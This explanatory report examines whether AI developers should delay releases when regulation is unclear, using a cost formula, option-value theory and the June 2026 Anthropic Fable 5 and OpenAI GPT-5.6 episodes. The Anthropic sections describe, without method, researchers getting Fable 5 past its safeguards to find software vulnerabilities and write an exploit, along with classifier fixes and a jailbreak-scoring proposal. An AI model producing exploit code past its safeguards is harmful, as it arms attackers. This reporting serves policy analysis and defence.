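# Should an AI developer delay a model release when the rules are unclear?

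## What unclear rules are and what a developer can do about them

An AI developer that has finished a model has to decide when, where and to whom to release it, often before any authority has settled what the law requires of the model. Legislators write general duties well before the products appear, agencies take months or years to interpret those duties, and courts rule later still. Until then the developer faces ambiguous guidance, meaning that a law or policy may apply to its product but no authority has said whether, how or from when.

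Sellers of digital tokens, commercial drones and genetic tests all had products ready to sell while regulators were still working out their positions, and their experience is some of the best evidence on what an AI developer should expect. AI adds a complication because some releases can't be undone. A developer can switch off a hosted model, which runs on its own servers, if the rules turn out badly, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and after that nobody can recall it. The stakes are highest with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

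A developer may also delay a release because the model is dangerous. People often confuse this reason with legal uncertainty, but a harmless model can violate a licensing rule and a dangerous one can be legal to release. The two kinds of delay also end at different points, one when the regulator answers and the other when the safety fix works.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

A developer's lawyers can get stuck on any of four questions.

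- Does the law cover the product? US export rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, and, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, nobody has settled whether a foreigner who types questions into a hosted model has received any.
- What standard does the law set? The European Union's AI Act of 2024 obliges makers of high-risk systems to manage risks and govern their data, but the technical standards that should turn those duties into tests were still missing when Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, examined the Act.
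- When does the law apply? Most of those duties were to start on 2 August 2026, until EU governments postponed them at the end of June to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* press release.
- Does the agency have the authority it asserts? In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to shut foreigners out of two models, and if using a model is no "release" of technology, the department had no power under its export rules to do that inside the United States.

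Waiting helps with some kinds of unclear rules more than others. Uncertainty about when a rule takes effect ends once the legislature sets a date. Courts usually settle disputes over an agency's authority, so waiting for the agency to clarify its own powers may not resolve the uncertainty.

Doubt about the standard is the difficult case. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe how lawmakers set general duties, regulators and standards bodies spell them out for particular technologies, and engineers translate the result into software requirements and tests. Regulators learn what a sensible test is partly by watching firms try to comply, so Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that nobody can remove all the uncertainty beforehand, and that a reasonable amount of it is useful. If they are right, an industry that waits as a whole for a clear standard could wait a long time, because regulators need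 evidence from firms that go ahead.

### What binds a firm and what only presses on it

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone it covers, and the agency that enforces it cannot rewrite it.

An agency makes a binding rule using power the legislature has delegated to it. American lawyers call this a legislative rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), the agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and publishes the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. Firms can then challenge the rule in court straight away.

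Guidance is an agency's statement of how it reads the law or intends to use its discretion. It does not have the force of law. The agency can skip the comment procedure, so it can issue guidance quickly and revoke it just as quickly.

Even so, firms can't simply ignore guidance. Regulated firms may feel pressure to follow it even when the agency never meant to bind them, and they may find it harder to challenge than a rule, because courts have sometimes refused to review a policy statement until the agency enforces it. Even judges can find it hard to tell guidance from a rule. The Congressional Research Service describes two cases from the federal appeals court in Washington, both about documents from the Environmental Protection Agency. The court declined to review one that told agency staff to recommend limits on mining projects. It did review another, on air-pollution monitoring, which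 carried the standard disclaimer of binding force but required state authorities to change the terms of companies' permits.

An informal request from an official has even less legal standing, and the firm may refuse it. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An executive order from the same month, quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, expressly created no licensing power over new models.

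A regulator's voluntary request can change the size of a future penalty without changing the law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, makes what it calls Project Guardian requests, in which it asks a company to watch for a particular buyer or item, suspend any such order, and call the bureau. These requests create no licence requirement. But BIS (2024) tells companies that it will treat cooperation as a mitigating factor in any later enforcement case, even an unrelated one, and that it will count it against a company if it goes ahead without a licence despite a warning sign the bureau had pointed out.

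The same bureau also sends is-informed letters, each of which notifies one firm that a named item now needs an export licence. The letter is binding, and a firm that ignores it can face administrative or criminal penalties, as with any other breach of a licence requirement. The department does not publish these letters, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that they often come before broader public restrictions. The recipient's competitors may therefore not know that the rules have changed.

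### Written assurances

A firm that wants certainty before it acts can ask the regulator for a comfort letter. This is the general name for any written assurance that the regulator will not treat a described plan as a breach.

The American form is the no-action letter. A firm describes what it plans to do, and if agency staff agree, they reply that they would not recommend enforcement on those facts. A letter from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to the requester on the facts stated, though staff may in some cases let other firms rely on it if their facts are substantially similar. Staff also reserve the right to change their position.

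The EU has a version for competition law, called the guidance letter. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) sets out the terms. A firm may ask about a plan it has not yet carried out if the planning is well advanced. The question must be one that existing law and published guidance do not answer, and the Commission must see wider value in answering it. Even if a request meets these conditions, the firm has no right to an answer.

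A firm that gets such a letter can normally expect not to be fined for following it in good faith, but the letter does not bind national courts or national competition authorities, and the European Commission may revoke it. Asking for one also carries a risk. The firm must hand over full information and its own legal assessment, which the Commission keeps and may use to open proceedings, even if the firm withdraws the request.

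A regulatory sandbox gives a firm more than a letter does. It is a supervised scheme in which the firm tests a product under agreed conditions, with some relief from enforcement. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. The AI Act requires every EU country to set one up for AI, alone or jointly, by 2 August 2027, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. If the firm keeps to a written plan agreed with the authority and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines under the Act. The firm remains liable for any damage the experiment does to other people, and the authority can halt the test. This is the most generous of these arrangements on paper, but few developers could have used it. By a count that Marcelin cites, only Spain among the 27 member states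 had a sandbox running in August 2025.

### The choices

The developer can wait until the authorities have said what they want. It can release the model on a good-faith reading of the law, meaning one that it sincerely holds, can defend, and wrote down before the release. Or it can ask the regulator for one of the assurances above and act on the reply.

A developer can also release a model partially. In a limited release, only selected users get access, either before general availability or instead of it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that customers first needed government clearance. Withholding means releasing a product in some countries but not others.

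Firms in other regulated industries have long sorted their options in much the same way. Marcus, Aragon-Correa and Pinkse (2011), in *Firms, Regulatory Uncertainty, and the Natural Environment*, gave managers five: gamble on the most probable rule, choose a route that works under any rule, delay, commit with fallbacks, or try to shape the rule. They thought gambling made sense where a manager could forecast the outcome or at least estimate its probability. They were wary of delay, citing the American car industry of the 1970s, which put off small cars after the price of oil rose 400 percent in a matter of weeks, then needed years to design and build them while foreign competitors took its customers. The example is an imperfect fit for unclear rules, because the shock came from the oil price and a car maker that guessed wrong about fuel economy faced no ban.

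Firms also combine responses. *Strategizing in an Unpredictable Climate* (2011), a worldwide survey of firms facing new climate regulation, found that the more uncertainty a firm perceived, the wider the range of strategies it used. A developer might well release at home, withhold abroad and ask for a letter at the same time.

A developer may also never release the product. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews why organisations drop AI systems or decline to build them, and lists a lack of regulatory guidance among the seven legal factors. The list does not show how often it is the deciding factor.

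### The sum that all sides argue over

Most arguments about delay concern the same few quantities. Suppose a product would earn its developer v a month and guidance will arrive in T months. With probability p, the guidance forbids the product, and a developer that released early loses F, which covers fines, the cost of withdrawal and damaged standing with the regulator. If the guidance allows the product, a developer that waited loses L by falling behind its rivals.

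A firm that releases earns vT during the wait and expects to lose pF. A firm that waits earns nothing in those months and expects to lose (1 − p)L. Subtract the second result from the first, and releasing beats waiting for the firm when

vT + (1 − p)L − pF > 0.

If v = 10, T = 6, L = 20, p = 0.3 and F = 200, with money in millions, the early earnings are 10 × 6 = 60, the expected loss to rivals that the firm avoids is 0.7 × 20 = 14, and the expected penalty is 0.3 × 200 = 60. The expected net gain from releasing is 60 + 14 − 60 = 14, so the firm releases.

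Suppose that early release also does an expected 30 million of harm to people other than the firm and its shareholders. The firm's own sum is still 14, but the public's is 14 − 30 = −16, so the public would prefer delay. The firm leaves out the harm to others, though nobody in the example has behaved badly or misread the law. One way for a legislature to make the firm take that harm into account is to set F high enough to deter early release.

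The firm's result is fragile. With the other numbers fixed, waiting becomes the better choice if p rises above about 36 percent, F exceeds about 247 million, or guidance would arrive in less than 4.6 months. The European Commission took about six to seven months over each of its first two guidance letters, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, and at that speed the firm would do better to release than to ask first and wait. If all its rivals waited too, L would be zero and the sum would be exactly zero, so the firm would have no reason to go first. Whether rivals would keep a promise to wait depends on whether it is a credible commitment, meaning one that others can expect them to keep because breaking it would leave them worse off.

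The formula omits the benefits that users get beyond what they pay. For a useful model, these could easily exceed the harm, and they count in favour of release. F and p are also guesses. A developer can rarely put a number on the chance of a ban, and is often in what Marcus and colleagues describe as a state where it can describe the possible outcomes but cannot give odds. The formula also treats p as fixed, though a regulator may hesitate to ban a product that millions of people already use.

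The public's figure is rougher than the firm's. It counts all of F as a loss to society, including any fine, but a fine only moves money to the treasury, while wasted work and stranded customers are real losses. Likewise, rivals gain what the firm loses to them. If F were entirely a fine and L entirely a transfer to rivals, the public's total would be 60 − 30 = +30, and the public would prefer release. The harm of 30 counts against release only if waiting would prevent it. If the same product would do the same damage six months later, delay mostly postpones the harm. For an open-weight model, the harm continues after the guidance arrives because copies stay in circulation.

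The later sections supply evidence on each quantity.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | monthly earnings from the product | 10 million | What delay costs in the market |
| T | months until guidance arrives | 6 | Whether asking brings an answer in time |
| L | ground lost to rivals by waiting, if the product proves lawful | 20 million | What delay costs in the market; Whether a promise to hold back can be believed |
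| p | chance that the guidance forbids the product | 0.3 | How regulators treated firms that moved first |
| F | cost to an early releaser if it does | 200 million | How regulators treated firms that moved first |
| Expected harm | damage to other people from early release | 30 million | Whether delay protects the public |

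## Two model releases in June 2026 under an unfinished US framework

In June 2026, two American developers faced this choice 17 days apart, under a policy that the president had announced but federal agencies had not yet written. Anthropic released a model to the public and switched it off three days later to comply with a government order. OpenAI agreed to start with about 20 approved customers and released its model to everyone after 13 days.

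### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June. An executive order directs federal agencies and does not by itself bind private companies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework designed with developers. The test would have a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would label a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could find out whether its model was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

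The 30 days in the order run up to the day the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, so general release could come later. Press reports often describe the 30 days instead as a wait before public release.

According to Just Security, Trump had little choice but to disclaim any licensing power, because courts would have blocked a licensing scheme that no statute authorized.

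Until the agencies finished the framework, a developer with a model ready to release could not learn whether the model was covered, what test it would face or how to volunteer for testing. OpenAI said in the same week that it would comply anyway, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*.

### Anthropic's release and the letter from Commerce

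On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few organisations that defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Officials already knew the Mythos name. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that a Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could use (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

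Anthropic had gone to governments before launching Fable. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which is a way round the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour at once. However, Anthropic does not claim in its public accounts that any official approved the launch, and the framework through which one might have done so did not exist.

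At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. From then on the company needed a licence to give either model to any foreigner anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick gave no reason and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

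Officials gave their reasons to reporters instead. An administration official told Axios that the ban was a response to another company's claim that it could jailbreak Mythos. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. The official also said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

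The claim that officials asked for a pause matters because, if it is true, Anthropic had a warning and went ahead on its own judgement. But it comes from one unnamed person whose side had an interest in presenting the letter as a last resort, and Anthropic mentions no such request in either of its two accounts.

Anthropic published the second of those accounts, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 30 June. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. The official had spoken of Mythos, which uses the same underlying model, but the difference matters to a regulator because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and Anthropic never offered it to the public.

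Anthropic disputed that the finding was dangerous. It repeated the work on other models and reported that several less capable ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, eight of which it named, could produce the same exploit. It also argued that no frontier developer could release anything if the government recalled a model whenever somebody found a narrow jailbreak.

These are Anthropic's tests of its own product. The closest thing to an independent assessment comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit. Its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. That finding would carry weight because the Commerce Department had imposed the ban, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. CAISI's standing in the government was also uncertain at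 the time. In the week of the launch, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* covered a directive that curbed the unit.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests they classify as harmful. Anthropic had set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would reach only harmless material. Anthropic calls this buffer a safety margin, and it placed the Amazon finding inside it.

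Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests to Fable go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But the classifier also blocks more ordinary coding and debugging requests.

If Anthropic is right about the finding, the fix made the product slightly worse without making anyone safer, and the company accepted that to get its models back. If Commerce was right, the fix made the product slightly worse for programmers but closed a real hole. Lutnick's next letter, dated 26 June, is consistent with either view. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's cooperation had brought "significant progress" and found the safeguards appropriate to the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands.

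That letter allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a third letter dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

As the controls were lifted, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that push the frontier in areas that matter to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with rivals and officials on a shared voluntary standard.

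It also proposed a way to score jailbreaks, because governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own description, the Amazon finding would score low on the first of these, so the scale also supports the company's side of the argument. The proposal is still an improvement on the situation on 12 June, when neither the developer nor the department could point to a threshold.

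### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready in the same weeks. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, including at chief executive Sam Altman's White House meetings in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. On 24 June Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it first. By the next day the White House's cyber and science offices had asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

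The limited release began on 26 June with around 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer or to keep the number so low.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives two reasons for going slowly, the government's request and the company's doubt about its own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three versions, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own, which put it below the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. The company added that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. The post therefore presents the delay as a response to both unclear rules and danger. On launch day, Altman wrote that the model was launching "in limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on", which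 suggests that the government's request was the deciding reason.

OpenAI promised general release within weeks and said it would help the administration turn the executive order into a repeatable process. It did not want customer-by-customer approval to become the norm, because that kept the best tools from people who needed them.

The administration gave its go-ahead by 8 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with officials and called their technical ability impressive. That description doesn't identify the changes, so it is little help in judging whether the 13 days made the model safer.

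### The two cases side by side

| | Anthropic, Fable 5 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost | About 19 days with no access, from 12 June to 1 July | 13 days of limited release, from 26 June to 9 July |
| Users affected | Everyone who had the model, "hundreds of millions" by Anthropic's count | Everyone outside the approved companies, who had to wait |
| Notice | The letter took effect at once; an official says an earlier request to pause failed | About a month of talks; news of the request broke a day before the launch |
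| Legal basis | An is-informed letter under export law, with penalties | None; the company agreed to a request |
| Change to the product | A new classifier that blocks more harmless requests | "Many changes", unspecified |

The two delays differed more in kind than in length. Anthropic took away a model customers had started to use, while OpenAI mostly withheld one they had never had. There was at least one exception, since Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat and had tested GPT-5.6 early, complained of losing access to it. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so Anthropic's figure of "hundreds of millions" of users probably counts people who could have opened the model, far fewer of whom had used it.

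Neither company knew beforehand how long it would wait, and neither the order nor the letter limited how long officials could take. The wait (T in the previous section's sum) was only two or three weeks for both companies, mainly because officials chose to finish quickly.

### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick relied on two provisions. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets its export bureau, BIS, require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied them to every foreigner in the world, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for that.

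The law firm identified a second way in which the letter was new. BIS had told companies in three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the letter was sent. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

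On the other hand, Commerce could argue that access to a model leaks some of its technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would work in court. Export rules do not treat giving a foreigner inside the United States a program's machine-readable form as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who has since joined Anthropic, suggested that individual answers from a model might count as controlled technology if someone needs them to build a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

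The department's process was also limited. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). On 18 June members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about what *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) called a significant new use of export powers. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce dropped the licence requirement a week later.

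A developer that read the export rules carefully on 9 June could have concluded in good faith, with three posted opinions to support it, that they did not apply to hosted models. It would still have lost its product on 12 June. Anthropic said it disagreed but complied the same evening, as most firms would when the alternative is a criminal penalty and a court case that could take months.

### Why the comparison says little about asking first

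OpenAI had the easier month, but it would be a mistake to attribute that to its weeks of talks with officials before the launch.

Anthropic says it had also spent ten weeks working with the Treasury, Commerce, two White House offices and the security agencies on the approach behind the executive order, in addition to the testing of Fable 5. If the unnamed official is right, the companies differed in that Anthropic refused a request to hold back and OpenAI accepted one. That would be evidence about refusing a request rather than about consulting officials, since a developer can ask for an official's view without promising to follow it.

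OpenAI also made its decision two weeks after Anthropic, a competitor, lost a product overnight. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats it as certain that OpenAI took note. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment can't explain why the talks began. It may well explain why OpenAI accepted a cap of 20 customers that it had not expected and did not like. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done on 26 June if Commerce had never written to Anthropic.

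On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI updated a specialised cybersecurity model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. OpenAI was also expanding its partnerships in seven other countries and the EU, yet the release drew little political reaction, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. The White House did not explain why it treated the two models differently. A single benchmark is a weak measure of danger, and officials may have been privately satisfied about who could use the model. But if capability had been the only reason for the ban, officials would probably have shown some public concern about a model that scored slightly higher.

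Anthropic had also been fighting the Defense Department since February over its designation as a "supply chain risk", and Axios noted reports that personality clashes had contributed to the June letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that outsiders could not easily tell whether officials were motivated by safety or by dislike of the company. Mayer Brown thought the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis in what was publicly known about the models' abilities. If dislike did influence officials, asking first would have helped Anthropic less than it helped OpenAI.

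Luck also matters here. Amazon's researchers happened to examine Fable 5 in its first days and alarm someone in government. There is no public sign that officials received a comparable report about GPT-5.6.

OpenAI talked to officials for a month without getting a firm date or firm conditions, and testing by government bodies did not protect Anthropic from a ban three days after launch. Anthropic might not have lost much more time by pausing than it lost anyway, since the official who complained about its refusal expected the lockdown to last only a few weeks.

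### The framework since August

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). On 4 August officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it.

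The public's information about the framework comes from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national-security risks, but defines neither phrase. Developers can submit a model, preferably when it is nearly ready to launch, for up to 30 days of review by officials from several parts of the administration. The framework excludes open-weight models, and its text expressly rules out reading it as a limit on open models after their release.

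Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can withdraw them after release. Washington also worries most about open-weight models from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to volunteer anyway. The exclusion could also have drawbacks for open-weight developers. Nolan (2026) found in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some of them fear customers will prefer products with government approval, and don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

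Volunteering places burdens on the developer that the order did not mention. While officials hold a model, the developer must keep it in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and its employees face limits on using it. Leading developers use unreleased models in their own work, so a 30-day review could slow research as well as sales.

The secrecy creates a new kind of ambiguous guidance for firms that were not invited, which have to guess what the government wants while a few competitors know roughly. OpenAI's go-ahead in July had the same drawback. It came without a public document like a no-action letter, which sets out facts that other firms can compare with their own position.

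The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By then AI companies had also signed a separate set of voluntary commitments with Trump, the White House Accord. Google said in July that it gave officials early access to a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, but the framework did not exist yet. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether officials have applied the framework consistently since August.

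### Governing by request

Critics with different politics describe the arrangement as licensing under another name. One is Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, who wrote the think tank's article and the October list of questions. Another is Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and thought it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

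Conner argues that the steps together created a licence, though no single one did. The order made review voluntary. Ten days later Commerce took a model off the market, and two weeks after that OpenAI accepted limits it disliked. A company may legally refuse an informal request, but it has to consider what happened to the last company that displeased the people asking. The weak point is again the unnamed official. Commerce punished Anthropic for refusing only if somebody had first made a request, and that has not been established. Even without such a request, a weaker form of the argument holds, since a developer may give in to a later request because it fears a sudden ban, whatever caused the last one.

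Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner gives the hypothetical example of officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but if it did, companies and voters would have no published criteria to judge the choice by and no reasoned decision to challenge in court.

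Informality does have advantages. Officials can make a request in days, while a statute takes years, and they can drop it as quickly, as they did for OpenAI. Commerce had no law written for what it saw as an urgent threat, and Mayer Brown points out that its improvised letters leave room for narrower public controls later. Keeping the cyber test secret is also easy to defend, since publishing it would help developers train to pass it and show attackers what officials look for. Those reasons do not justify secrecy about the rest of the framework, such as who reviews a model, how long they may take and how a developer can object.

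The two sides disagree less than the quarrel suggests about whether the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. On the night it shut Fable 5 down, Anthropic wrote that the government should have that power under a transparent statutory process. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would give the job to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

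## The case for waiting until the rules are clear

Anthropic could switch its models off when the Commerce Department's letter arrived in June, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't do that. The argument for waiting starts with irreversible steps like this one. A firm that takes such a step shortly before it would have learned whether it was legal gives up the chance to find out first.

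### What the chance to wait is worth

Economists call the value of that chance "option value." A firm that has not yet committed holds something like a financial option, since it may go ahead later but doesn't have to. Pindyck explained the idea with an imaginary factory in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), and later wrote a book on the theory with Avinash Dixit.

The factory costs $800, lasts forever and makes one widget a year at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected income from a factory built today is worth $1,100, so the owner expects to gain $300. A manager who follows the usual business-school rule of investing whenever expected income exceeds cost would build.

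The owner can do better by waiting a year and building only if the price rises. That plan is worth $386 today, which is $86 more than building now, and the $86 is the value of being able to wait. The owner gives up a year's sales but avoids getting stuck with an $800 factory whose widgets will bring in only $550.

Waiting is worth the extra $86 only because the owner can't recover the $800 and can still build next year. If the factory cost less than about $642, the owner should build at once, because a year's lost sales would outweigh the loss that waiting could avoid. Pindyck adds that a firm sometimes cannot wait, for instance when a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

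In *The influence of regulatory uncertainty on investments*, Schwark (2009) applied the theory to power companies, whose rules can change from one day to the next. Schwark concluded that postponing makes the most sense when a firm can't put its investment to another use and the rules are very uncertain, and that the firm should go ahead when the investment is flexible and the rules are fairly settled. For cases in between, Schwark favoured committing in stages.

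### Why the case is stronger for open-weight models

In the first section's example, guidance arrives in six months and forbids the product with probability 0.3. If a lawful product would also earn 100 million after the guidance arrives, releasing a hosted model is worth 60 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 70 million, and waiting is worth 0.7 × (100 − 20) = 56 million. Releasing is still worth 14 million more than waiting.

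Now suppose the model is open-weight, and a ban would cost its developer 300 million instead of 200 million because it is responsible for copies it can't withdraw. Releasing is worth 60 + 70 − 90 = 40 million, so a developer that considered only whether the release would be profitable would go ahead. But waiting is still worth 56 million, so releasing would leave the developer 16 million worse off than waiting.

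The law may also be unclear about whether the developer is liable for the copies. If nobody can make it pay, the cost of a ban stays at 200 million and the firm releases, while other people bear the extra damage. The example put the harm from early release at 30 million over six months, or 5 million a month. If copies of a forbidden model kept causing harm at that rate for two years after the ban, they would add 120 million, and 30 percent of that is 36 million. Subtracting 36 million from the public's two possible totals in the first section changes them from −16 and +30 to −52 and −6, so the public would prefer delay in both cases. This calculation omits the copies' continued usefulness to people, which for some models could make release the better choice for the public.

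Switching off a hosted model doesn't undo the harm it has already done, and a rival may have trained a model on its answers. But on the day the guidance arrives, the developer can stop its own model from doing further damage, so the argument for waiting is much weaker for a hosted model.

A developer could release a hosted version first and publish the weights once the rules are clear, the kind of staged commitment Schwark recommends. This keeps much of the early income and postpones only publishing the weights, which cannot be undone. It helps less if customers need to run the model on their own machines.

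### If the guidance never comes

Pindyck's owner knows that the price will settle next year, but a developer cannot be sure that guidance will ever come. If the regulator never gives guidance, it never announces a ban either. With the open-weight figures above, a developer that had released would then keep 60 + 100 = 160 million, and one that kept waiting would earn nothing. Waiting is the better choice only if the developer is at least about 91 percent sure that the guidance will come.

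Setting an end date lowers how sure a developer needs to be, to about 83 percent if it resolves to release after six months of silence. A larger irreversible loss also justifies more patience. If a ban would cost 500 million, even a developer with no end date needs to be only about 68 percent sure.

Waiting makes most sense when the rules will become clear on a known date, though such dates can slip, as they did for the AI Act's high-risk duties. Marcus and colleagues thought delay suited technologies that might never fulfil their promise, such as fuel from algae, where a firm loses little by waiting. A finished frontier model is different, because its developer has already spent the money and its rivals are improving their own models.

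### Who pays for clarity

The best evidence that later firms benefit from clearer guidance comes from US medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a high-risk device, such as a heart valve, before anyone can sell it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, compared the first device of each type with those that followed. According to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), a working version of the study covered 847 approvals from 1977 to 2007 across 249 product codes (the FDA's device categories).

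The first device took 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer to get through approval. Stern estimated that a delay of that length costs more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

Stern found that technological novelty made little difference to the delay, which suggests that reviewers' need for more time to understand a new technology doesn't explain it. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA first approved one in 1983, and from 1998 it put some modified versions under a new product code. Those versions met the same delay, though the agency had been reviewing defibrillators for years.

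Confusion about procedure slowed the approval of medical devices. FDA staff were unsure how to weigh different kinds of clinical study, and firms were unsure what data to collect, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. After the FDA published guidance on nine types of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. The reduction ranged from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 for stents that release a drug. Some of it might have happened without the guidance, since an agency probably publishes guidance once it has worked out how to judge a product.

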